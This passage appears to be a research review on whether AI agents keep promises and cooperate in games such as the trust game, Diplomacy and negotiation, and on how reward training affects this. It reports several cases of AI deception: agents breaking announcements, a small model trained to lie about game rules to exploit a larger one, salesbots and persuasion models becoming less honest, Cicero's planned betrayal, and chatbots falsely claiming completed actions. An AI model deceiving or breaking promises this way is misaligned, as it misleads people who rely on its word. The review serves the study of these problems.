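Some models became much more reliable as the rounds went on. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke 100% of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds.

The dishes they ordered barely changed. Each diner gets a payoff of 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. Claude's average payoff was 2.00 from the first round on, so the agents were ordering the expensive dish throughout. At first they announced the cheap dish, but later most of them announced the expensive one. That was more honest, but they hadn't learned to keep a promise to order the cheap dish, which would have made them all better off.

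In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. But their payoffs show that only Claude's agents were keeping promises to contribute. GPT's average payoff ended at 5.03, so its agents were announcing that they would contribute almost nothing, and doing so. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its average contribution rose from zero to only about 2 of the 5 tokens.

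Even this may not reflect a disposition to keep promises. Every breach was public, the same agents met again, and they weren't told when the game would end. A selfish agent could have contributed in order to encourage the others.

### Broken announcements that hurt no one

In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama's agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, slightly more than GPT-5.2's agents did, yet their average payoff was 2.99, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2's. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Each gave up a larger payoff by doing so, which benefited the other diners. Their announcements were false, but they cooperated and exploited nobody.

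It still did some damage. Llama agents rated each other's trustworthiness at about 1.1 out of 5, close to the lowest possible score, even though they were all cooperating. In the El Farol Bar game, nearly all of them announced that they would go and then stayed home, so they earned almost nothing, although two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each. The agents could in principle have learned as much from reliably false announcements as from true ones by reversing them, but they evidently didn't do this in that game.

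To interpret a breach rate, we therefore need to know at least what the agent would have gained by keeping its word and how much the breach harmed everyone else. Frequent breaches that do little harm, as with Llama's dinners, point to poor communication more than selfishness.

### Models that read announcements differently

Many automated markets and supply chains will contain agents from several developers. To test how different models interact, Shi and colleagues placed one agent among four copies of another model. These are the average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when the lone agent announced first.

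| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama lost heavily when surrounded by the other models, which did very well when surrounded by Llama agents. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute them to Llama treating an announcement as a commitment and adjusting to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. When the others announce the cheap dish, Llama orders it too, then helps pay for the expensive dishes they actually order. Hearing all four announcements first lowered Llama's payoff further, to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

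Llama's losses are clear, but it is less certain that they come from taking announcements at face value. In its own groups, Llama ordered the cheap dish even though everyone had announced the expensive one, so it wasn't simply trusting the announcements there. Its payoffs in the mixed groups imply that it ordered the cheap dish about 31% of the time among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents, compared with almost always among its own copies. It therefore adjusted to its partners, but not enough to avoid losses. An agent that sometimes cooperates with partners who never do will lose money however it interprets their messages. The explanation also doesn't predict that two Llama agents placed among three GPT agents would earn 2.85 more than the GPT agents, as they did.

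Claude and GPT had no such trouble with each other. In the first round, about 90% of each model's agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them announced the expensive dish and ordered it, and their ratings of each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. Their payoffs stayed at 2.00. The ratings tracked whether a partner's announcements could be trusted, so an agent could earn a high rating by reliably announcing that it would not cooperate.

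Some of this confusion might be avoidable, because nobody had told the agents whether an announcement was a forecast or a promise. Developers could give agents separate ways to say "I expect to" and "I promise to", and require them to keep their promises. Agents could still break them, but it would be clear what counts as a breach. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether explicitly telling agents what announcements mean would close the gaps.

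### Business partners, contracts and silence

Models may calculate their payoffs in an abstract game when they would not in a more realistic situation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models from early 2025 in MoralSim, a simulation in which each ran a business. In one setting, two partners in a joint venture had signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully, and each could gain by under-reporting. In the others, rival companies could violate their users' privacy or make a cheaper but more polluting cleaning product.

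Each story was based on a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods game against a partner that either always cooperated or always defected. Cooperation rates ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more in the stories than in the bare games. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20% to 68%, for example, while Qwen3-235B's rose only from 0% to 8%.

These averages measure cooperation, not promise-keeping, because they combine the contract with settings where the agents had promised each other nothing. Even on the contract, an agent that always keeps its promises might have scored below 100%, because half the partners always misreported, and many people would say that a partner who cheats first releases the other from the agreement.

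The prompts in the one-shot experiment told models to maximise their payout, which could explain why they broke promises. In MoralSim, Backmann and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, and Qwen3-235B still chose the selfish option more than 90% of the time. Qwen3-235B was one of the models that broke every promised contribution in the one-shot experiment, so the instruction is probably not the whole explanation for its behaviour there. The more cooperative models tended to cooperate at their own expense. In some MoralSim runs, a payoff below a threshold ended the simulation. GPT-4o always stayed above the threshold when the games had no moral story, but it did so in only 54% of the rounds that carried this risk when the story gave it a moral reason to cooperate.

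Shi's thesis studies a looser setting, in which agents gather resources, pursue goals described in a story, and talk freely without having to announce anything. Deception depended more on how scarce resources were than on whether the agents' goals conflicted, and it happened mostly in private conversations. Agents that planned to deceive tended to withhold what they knew.

The simulation measures honesty about resources, not promise-keeping, but it shows a limit of any test that counts broken promises. An agent that intends to defect can avoid a bad record by promising nothing. A truster who knows this can treat the absence of a promise as a warning. Experimenters should record how often an agent declines to make a promise as well as how often it breaks one.

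### Promises an agent has no way to keep

An agent can also fail to keep a promise when it gains nothing by breaking it. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to, because it won't run again until the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give that name to promises that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out.

The user, like a truster whose partner takes the 14, has relied on something that never happens. But the causes and remedies differ. A defector could do the work but prefers not to, so a penalty or a stronger aversion to breaking promises could change its behaviour. An incapable agent would fail to deliver whatever the penalty. Its mistake was making a promise it already couldn't keep, unlike the painter, whose picture burns only after the sale.

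Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders, callbacks and summaries to be sent the next morning. Four small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters), with no tools and no description of their own limits, failed in 45.9% of responses. They made a promise they couldn't keep in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%.

The failure rate depends on the requests and on the automated judge that labelled the answers. It was 52% on requests the researchers wrote from templates, which made up just over half the total, and 26% on requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands. The judge also flagged some answers that human reviewers considered acceptable. Allowing for all such disagreements would lower the overall failure rate to 31.5%.

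GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2026, failed in only 4.4% of responses. In 82%, it either said that it couldn't do what the user wanted or explained how the user could arrange it. None of its 5,860 responses in the study falsely claimed that it had done something. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own, but bias toward its own responses is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

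This is good evidence that a recent model can recognise the limits of what it can promise, but it doesn't show how GPT-6.1 Sol would act if it could keep a promise and would gain by breaking it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in Shi and colleagues' games, and the newer models may break their promises more or less often.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The first was a short statement of facts, for example that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. The second was a set of instructions never to promise an action without arranging it. The third was a program that checked each answer and had the model rewrite any that failed. They tested each remedy on agents without tools and on agents that could schedule tasks and reminders.

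| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Give instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

Telling a model what it couldn't do nearly halved the failures when it had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler. A common failure with the scheduler was to promise a reminder and then not set one. About 8% of the promises that required the scheduler failed this way, after excluding replies that were really asking for more details. These agents were able to keep their promises and had no reason to break them, so the failure was closer to forgetting than to incapacity or defection.

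Instructions reduced failures partly by making the models refuse requests for reminders they could have set. The checker did better, but it worked by removing the promise from the reply, so the user still got no reminder. None of the three remedies made the models reliably set the reminders they promised. Tang and colleagues conclude that this would require a change to the model itself.

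## What does training on reward do to promise-keeping by default?

In the trust game, once the truster has relied on the promise, breaking it earns 14 and keeping it earns 10. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns more, so a developer who trains an agent only on its own payoff should expect it to break more promises as training goes on. The game is simple enough that we can calculate how fast this happens and what could stop it.

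### How training wears down a habit

Suppose the agent keeps its promise with probability *p*, which depends on a single adjustable number, *θ*, that stands in for all the weights of a real network. A common choice is the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*θ*)), which is always between 0 and 1. If the truster always relies on the promise, the agent's expected reward is 10*p* + 14(1 − *p*), or 14 − 4*p*.

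Increasing *θ* raises *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward changes at the rate −4*p*(1 − *p*), which is the gradient. Each update moves *θ* by this gradient times a step size. The gradient is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 1, so the average update makes the agent less reliable.

| Promises kept now | Gradient | Updates until the agent keeps only half (step size 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
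| 99.9% | −0.004 | About 2,500 |
| 99% | −0.04 | About 270 |
| 90% | −0.36 | About 33 |
| 50% | −1 | – |

A strong habit of keeping promises erodes slowly at first because an agent that rarely breaks promises has few chances to learn what it would gain by doing so. An agent that starts out keeping 99% of its promises still keeps about 96% after 200 updates, which a developer could easily mistake for stability, but it falls to 50% over the next 70 updates. Only an agent that never breaks a promise during training is safe from this decline, since training can't reinforce something the agent never tries.

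In this game, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model stops the decline in promise-keeping partway. Training with the penalty multiplies the original odds of keeping the promise by exp(−4/*β*), where *β* is the penalty's weight. An agent that starts out keeping its promise 99% of the time ends up at about 64% with a weight of 1 and 97% with a weight of 4, though a larger gain from breaking the promise would lower both figures.

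### When the truster reacts

So far the truster has relied on every promise, however often the agent broke its word. Now suppose the truster relies with probability *T*, which rises with *p* at the rate *T*′. The agent's expected reward is then 5 + *T*(9 − 4*p*), and its derivative in *p* is *T*′(9 − 4*p*) − 4*T*. The first term is the reward the agent gains because more trusters rely on it, and the second is the reward it gives up by keeping promises to trusters who have already relied on it.

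The total can be positive. If trusters rely on the agent exactly as often as it keeps its word, then at *p* = 0.5 the extra trust adds 7 and the forgone temptation subtracts 2. The agent would therefore do better by becoming more reliable, all the way to *p* = 1.

The result is worse when trusters react abruptly. A truster who cares only about its own payoff relies on the promise whenever *p* is above one half, because relying then earns it more than 5 on average. Keeping more than just over half its promises wins the agent no more trust from such trusters, so it does best by stopping there, which earns it almost 12 per game.

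Ordinary training doesn't account for either kind of reaction within a single game. A policy gradient, the standard calculation in reinforcement learning, estimates how the reward would change if the agent alone acted differently. The truster has already decided in each game the agent learns from, so *T* is fixed, *T*′ drops out, and only −4*T* remains. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) call agents that learn this way naive learners, because they treat the other agent as a static part of their surroundings.

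The omission matters most when the truster is learning too. If the truster adjusts *T* by gradient steps of size *η*, its next step increases with *p* at the rate 10*η*, so the missing term is 10*η*(9 − 4*p*). Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule that includes a term of this kind. Without that term, the promiser becomes less reliable until the truster learns to stay out, and both end up with 5. Training then stops changing the promiser's reliability, because nobody relies on its promises.

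### Later rounds with partners who retaliate

Training scores an agent over an episode, which can include many rounds. Suppose an episode is ten rounds of the trust game with a truster who permanently stops relying on the agent once it breaks a promise. Breaking the first promise earns 59 in total, keeping all ten earns 100, and breaking only the last earns 104. The ordinary gradient now favours keeping promises in the first nine rounds, because the score includes the reward the agent loses when the truster stops relying on it, but it still favours breaking the last one.

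Some existing models behave much like this. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games in which they could cooperate or defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. The models had made no promises, and we can't tell from the tests which part of their training produced the difference.

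The possibility of retaliation isn't enough to produce cooperation if the partners haven't learned to retaliate. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, naive learners usually ended up defecting on each other even in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for agents trained only against another learner in 100-round games. The same training method produced cooperation when half the episodes were instead against a varied set of fixed strategies, many of which reacted to the previous round.

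Patience and memory also help agents learn to cooperate. *Decoding trust* studied agents that keep a running estimate of each action's long-run reward. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that such agents became trusting and trustworthy in a trust game when they revised their estimates slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. Like the prisoner's dilemma experiments, this work concerns cooperation without promises.

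### Language models trained to earn points

Language models might resist the pressure to defect, because they begin with habits learned from human writing. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained the models by self-play, rewarding each player for its own points, in three games of ten rounds:

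- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the researchers labelled the actions A and B so that the models were less likely to recognise the game.
- **Split No-Comm:** two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently, without talking.
- **Trust-and-Split:** two players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes a coin worth 10 to its holder instead of 1. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

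Every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those their partner valued more.

In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other truthfully which hand they held, then both claimed all ten coins. They averaged 27.5 points per round, although they could have averaged 50 by giving every coin to the player with the winning hand. By claiming everything, the player with the losing hand gained 5 points and lowered its partner's score by 50. The agents probably stayed honest because they had nothing to gain by lying to a partner who would claim all the coins anyway. Stating one's hand is not a promise, so the agents broke no commitments, but their honesty did not lead them to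 cooperate.

The players had ten rounds in which to punish greed, and each round ended by revealing both hands and both claims. But both players were copies of the same model and became greedy together. Piche and colleagues also used a method called Advantage Alignment to produce a partner that punished greed and then forgave it. When they kept this partner fixed and used the same ordinary training on an agent playing against it, the agent learned to cooperate. They used little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more of the initial cooperation.

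### A small model learns to cheat a large one

Piche and colleagues found that a model trained on reward stopped being honest once lying could increase its reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 17 times as large, which they kept fixed and set to low reasoning effort. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the large one, and the gap between them kept growing.

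The trained agent sometimes misstated the rules. When it had scissors and knew its partner had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should claim fewer. Its partner, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted this. In the example the researchers examined, GPT-OSS-120B spent its reasoning on arithmetic and didn't consider that the agent might be deceiving it. The researchers saw the same kind of exploitation in a single training run against GPT-5 nano.

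The lie was a false claim about the rules, not a broken promise, but an agent could learn to make and break promises in the same way. The reward depended only on points, and lying earned points because the partner believed false statements. False promises would presumably have earned points with that partner too.

### Training to sell, persuade and win votes

Similar effects appear in settings closer to business. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to haggle over groceries, with its share of the available gain as the reward. Another model, which knew both sides' true price limits, rated the honesty of each bargainer's claims from 0 to 4. Training a buyer lowered its honesty rating by 0.35, and training a seller lowered it by up to 0.72. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's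 limit, so the buyer lost money.

When one model learned both roles by self-play, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. In an example from this version, its messages were nearly as bland as before training, but its offers were more extreme. The honesty ratings may therefore partly reflect prices rather than lies, and none of the claims were promises.

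Miceli-Barone and colleagues had the model make sixteen attempts at each situation and rewarded each attempt according to its rank. If a developer trained a model on the trust game this way, only the order of the payoffs would matter, so breaking a promise would become more likely just as quickly for a gain of 4 cents as for a gain of 4 dollars.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that win over audiences. Twenty simulated readers chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages that most readers preferred. The table below shows the share of messages that an automated judge flagged, using the version of the training in which the models also learned to predict what readers thought.

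| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims usually became more common even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. Qwen also misrepresented products more often in sales, but its pitches became hardly any more successful, so competitive pressure isn't a complete explanation. The messages described products, opponents and events, and the study didn't test whether the models kept promises.

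Rewarding a model only for winning can also give too noisy a signal to teach it much. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to mislead or unmask each other. When the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, results were unstable. In one game, the win rate reached about 88% during training but ended at about 38%. A win depends on many statements and votes, and on other players' mistakes, so it is weak evidence of whether any one action helped.

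A more specific reward worked better. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a player allied with the hidden werewolf for steering other people's votes towards an innocent player. All five models tested improved at this, some only slightly. The deception was within the rules and broke no promise. Still, the contrast suggests that a reward closely tied to the profit from each deal might erode promise-keeping faster than a reward given only for the final result of a long task.

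### Lessons from games where defection wins

Models can become uncooperative after experiencing defection, even when their weights don't change. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play a series of short social dilemmas and then a ten-round game in which players could contribute to a common pool and pay to punish each other. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' next prompts. Models that went through the whole series earned 27.4% less in the final game than models that went straight to it.

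Madmoun and Lahlou call the main cause "learned pessimism". In 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full series, models carried the expectation of defection into the longer game, where cooperation could have benefited them. One model decided to defect starting in the first round to avoid being the only cooperator.

The strategic lessons lowered earnings, not the practice itself. When the researchers kept the same games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, players earned 251.1 tokens on average, compared with 153.6 with the strategic lessons and 211.7 with no earlier games. The study therefore shows the effect of written advice, and can't show whether reinforcement learning on the same games would produce lasting pessimism. The games also involved no promises.

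### Would promises be an exception?

None of these training studies tested whether agents keep promises, and most used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's strongest models. In the trust game, breaking a promise raises the agent's reward by 4, like any other breach of trust, so there is little reason to expect promises to be an exception. A model that has learned from human writing to take promises seriously may start out keeping them 99% of the time instead of 50%, which would slow the erosion. But promises also persuade more trusters to rely on the agent, and the pull towards breaking them, −4*T*, grows with trust.

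Reward also affects which promises an agent makes. If a promise makes trusters 30 percentage points more likely to rely on the agent, it adds 1.5 to the expected payoff of a keeper, who gains 5 each time it is trusted, and 2.7 to that of a breaker, who gains 9. Training on payoffs therefore pushes breakers more strongly to make promises. Some people who plan to take the money would rather stay silent than lie, but an agent would not learn that reluctance from the reward.

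The closest evidence on trained agents comes from bargaining. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that training small models on reward raised the share of their messages containing firm language, such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable", from 3% to 23% in negotiations based on Craigslist and from 2% to 43% in job interviews. A final offer commits the speaker to refusing anything worse, so it is more like a threat than a promise to help someone. The agents also conceded more slowly, but a count of firm phrases doesn't show how often the agents stood by what they said.

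Language models break explicit agreements when they gain by it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested models on contracts that they negotiated in ordinary language and then had to carry out. Forbidding breaches in the prompt made them less common, as did incentives based on repeated dealings, but both often substantially reduced the agents' gains. The paper tested existing models without training them, and it leaves open how to train a model to honour its contracts.

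## Which training methods have made agents cooperate when defecting pays?

One way to stop an agent from making false promises is to generate its messages from its plans. Meta used a similar approach in 2022 to build Cicero, an AI player of the board game Diplomacy, but Cicero still broke promises.

### Honest messages about plans that change

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private, then submit their moves at the same time. They need each other's support to advance, but the rules let a player promise to help a neighbour and then invade. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AI agent Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% in 40 online games against people, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

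Cicero combined a planner with a language model. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's best moves in response. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote messages that fitted those moves. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the model wasn't given it.

But Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest one at the end of the turn. It could promise support that it planned to give, then attack instead because a message from another player had changed its plan. When choosing its own moves, it gave a little weight to what a person would probably do after the same conversation. It gave this more weight when predicting other players' moves, so it predicted that they would act more in line with the conversation than it did.

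Cicero was even less bound by promises about later turns. Its planner chose moves only for the current turn and used a model that imitated human players to fill in later turns. Cicero also ignored how its messages might affect its relationships over the whole game, so it had no reason to protect its reputation. Because an honest message could warn a victim, a filter removed messages that would make Cicero's intended moves less valuable.

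Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and accused Cicero of planned deception as well as betrayal. In one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then offered to defend England if anyone moved there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero didn't just change its mind, because it made the offer to England after planning the betrayal.

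Shortly after the launch, Meta's team wrote on Reddit as MetaAI_Official that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". This fits many of the betrayals, but it doesn't explain the North Sea case. Possibly, Cicero's promise to England was about what it would do later, which the planner didn't control. The filter for messages that contradicted the plan also caught only about 65% of them in a test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero by what it led other players to believe, so the developers' good intentions don't affect the classification.

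*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often Cicero broke its word, using a program to compare what players said with what they did in 24 games with a total of 69 human players. The program flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of these flags were correct, and the program checked individual moves, so it could miss the betrayal of an alliance. Many messages contained no promise, so the share of promises that Cicero broke must be higher than 0.76%. Still, there is no sign that Cicero was less reliable than the people it played against.

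Cicero was designed to base its messages on its plans, but its plans depended only weakly on what it had said earlier. An agent needs that second dependence to keep promises, and a developer who wants to strengthen it has to change what the agent gains by breaking its word.

### Turning guilt into a reward

Researchers can encourage agents to cooperate by adding an intrinsic reward to the game's payoff. In an early example from 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave reinforcement learning agents an aversion to inequity. In the usual form of inequity aversion, an agent loses a little reward for each point it is behind others, which resembles envy, and for each point it is ahead of them, which resembles guilt.

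In the trust game, breaking the promise earns the promiser 4 points more than keeping it and puts the promiser 14 points ahead of the other player. Keeping it leaves them equal. If guilt subtracts *β* points for each point ahead, breaking the promise subtracts 14*β*, so the promiser keeps it when *β* is above 4/14, or about 0.29. As the payoff for breaking the promise rises, guilt grows more slowly than the gain unless *β* is at least 1. With a *β* of 0.5, the promiser breaks the promise once doing so pays more than 20 points.

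Inequity aversion trains cooperation rather than promise-keeping, because it penalises unequal outcomes whether or not anyone made a promise. It can also leave an agent open to exploitation. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) notes that other kinds of agents exploited Hughes's inequity-averse agents.

### A penalty for defecting against a cooperator

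An intrinsic reward can instead penalise a particular act. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this on Gemma2-2b, a small Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got nothing. The prompt included the action labels "action1" and "action2", both players' previous moves, and an instruction to get the highest possible score.

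The researchers trained separate copies of the model on four rewards:

- **Game:** the model's own payoff.
- **Deontological:** a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise nothing. Deontological ethics judges acts by whether they follow a rule.
- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' payoffs.
- **Game plus deontological:** the model's own payoff, minus the same penalty.

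Without the penalty, defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating in the current round. These are the combined rewards once the penalty applies.

| Model's move | Partner cooperates now | Partner defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, after the partner defected last time | 4 | 1 |
| Defect, after the partner cooperated last time | 1 | −2 |

After a partner has cooperated, the model now gets 2 more points by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the partner does next. It still gets 1 more point by defecting if the partner has just defected. The best move in each round is therefore to copy the partner's last move. The model's main training partner also played this strategy, which is called tit-for-tat.

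The model trained on its own payoff learned to defect almost all the time. That was a poor result even for a selfish agent, because defecting forever against tit-for-tat earns about 1 per round, while cooperating earns 3. The most likely reason is that training credited each move only with that round's payoff, so the partner's later retaliation did not count against defecting.

The model trained on the penalty alone almost completely stopped defecting against partners who had just cooperated. It also cooperated more overall, although nothing in its reward favoured cooperating with a defector. The model trained on the total payoff learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. The model trained on the combined reward cooperated about half the time overall but avoided defecting after its partner cooperated. Results were similar when two models trained together, with slightly more defection under the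 total-payoff and combined rewards.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether training could make a selfish model more cooperative. They trained it on its own payoff for 500 episodes, then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. It became more cooperative, but still ended training less cooperative than models that had received the moral reward throughout. Those models had twice as many episodes with the moral reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether selfish behavior is especially hard to undo.

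### A price or a rule?

A penalty of 3 outweighs the gain from defecting when that gain is 1. It wouldn't be enough in the trust game, where breaking the promise gains 4. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 4, the gain would also be 4, and a model trained on the combined reward at those payoffs would do better by defecting and accepting the penalty.

The purely deontological reward leaves out the game's payoffs, so the model gets −3 for defecting however much it could win by doing so. But the model may not have learned a rule that holds when the gain from defecting is larger, because the payoffs never changed during training. It would have earned the same reward whether it learned "don't defect against someone who has just cooperated", "don't defect for a gain of 1", or only which label to output after which history.

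Tennant and colleagues also tested their models in four other games, but exploiting a cooperating partner never gained more than 2 in any of them. A model that had learned to treat exploitation as carrying a penalty of 3 could therefore have passed. Distinguishing it from a model that refuses to exploit a partner whatever the gain would require a game where exploitation gains more than 3.

Training on varied stakes would make the difference matter earlier. If the gain from defecting ranged from 1 to 10, a model trained on the combined reward would learn to defect whenever the gain was above 3. The deontological reward would still penalise those defections, so a model trained on it would have to learn to ignore the size of the gain, at least up to 10.

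### Teaching a model to reason morally

In about one in six of the early runs by Tennant and colleagues, the model never produced a valid move, so reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its training examples already contain the behaviour the developer wants.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on just 400 worked examples. Each example described a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, then worked through the reasoning to an answer. The payoffs varied between examples. One set of answers gave the choices of the selfish *homo economicus*, and the other gave those of *homo moralis*, an economic model of a person who also considers what would happen if everyone acted as he does.

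*Homo moralis* gives weight 1 − *κ* to the payoff he expects from other people as they are, and weight *κ* to the payoff he would get if the other player used the same strategy as him. Lu and colleagues set *κ* at 0.5.

Suppose this agent is equally likely to be the truster or the promiser in the trust game, and expects trusters always to rely on promises. If everyone relied on promises and kept them, it would average 10. If everyone relied on promises but broke them, it would get 0 as the truster and 14 as the promiser, for an average of 7. Keeping promises therefore gains 3 by this standard, but loses 2 by the selfish standard, because the agent gives up 4 in the half of games where it is the promiser. If the two standards have equal weight, keeping the promise scores half a point higher than breaking it, so the agent keeps it.

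*Homo moralis* also breaks its promises when breaking them pays enough, and it doesn't take much. If breaking the promise paid 16, players would average 8 if everyone broke their promises, so keeping promises would gain only 2 by the moral standard and lose 3 by the selfish one, and the agent would break its promise. Once breaking pays more than 20, even the moral half of the calculation favours it, because players who didn't know which role they would get would do better on average if everyone broke their promises.

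The table compares the fine-tuned models with the original GPT-4o and with 112 people from an earlier study, over six versions of each game.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o | After moral training | After selfish training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the first player cooperated | 31% | 98% | 89% | 0% |
| Returned money in a trust game | 33% | 95% | 88% | 55% |

Moral training made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative, because it already cooperated nearly all the time. The training also made the model somewhat more sensitive to the payoffs. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned a total of 90, whereas one player exploiting the other produced a total of 100, and the morally trained model cooperated only 32% of the time. It always cooperated in the other five versions, where cooperation produced the larger total. This is roughly what the theory predicts.

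Results were less consistent in the trust game, which did not appear in the training examples. In two versions, exploitation and sharing produced the same total, so the *homo moralis* model should have kept everything in both. Instead, it returned money 30% of the time when keeping everything would have gained it 30, and 100% of the time when keeping everything would have gained it 40. Neither a fixed threshold for defecting nor the moral formula would explain why it shared more often when it had more to gain by keeping everything. The selfish model was also inconsistent. It returned money in more than half of cases, though a purely selfish player never would.

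The starting model also matters a lot. Lu and colleagues tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models trained for step-by-step reasoning, without any fine-tuning, and both models almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game. Giving these models the moral training would be more informative, because they have more room to become cooperative. None of these games included a promise, so the results concern cooperation rather than keeping commitments.

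### Training an agent to reciprocate

An agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained language models on the sum of both players' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game, these models averaged 49.9 points per round out of a possible 50 when they played each other. But when they played models trained only on their own reward, they got 17.5 and their opponents got 50.6.

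Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that trains an agent to respond to how its partner treats it. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage for the agent itself, *A*. Leaving aside an overall discount for later rounds, Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

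*A* + *βγBH*

Here *B* is the partner's advantage in the same round. *H*, the history, is the sum of the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds. The discount factor *γ* makes more distant rounds count less, and *β* sets the strength of the whole extra term.

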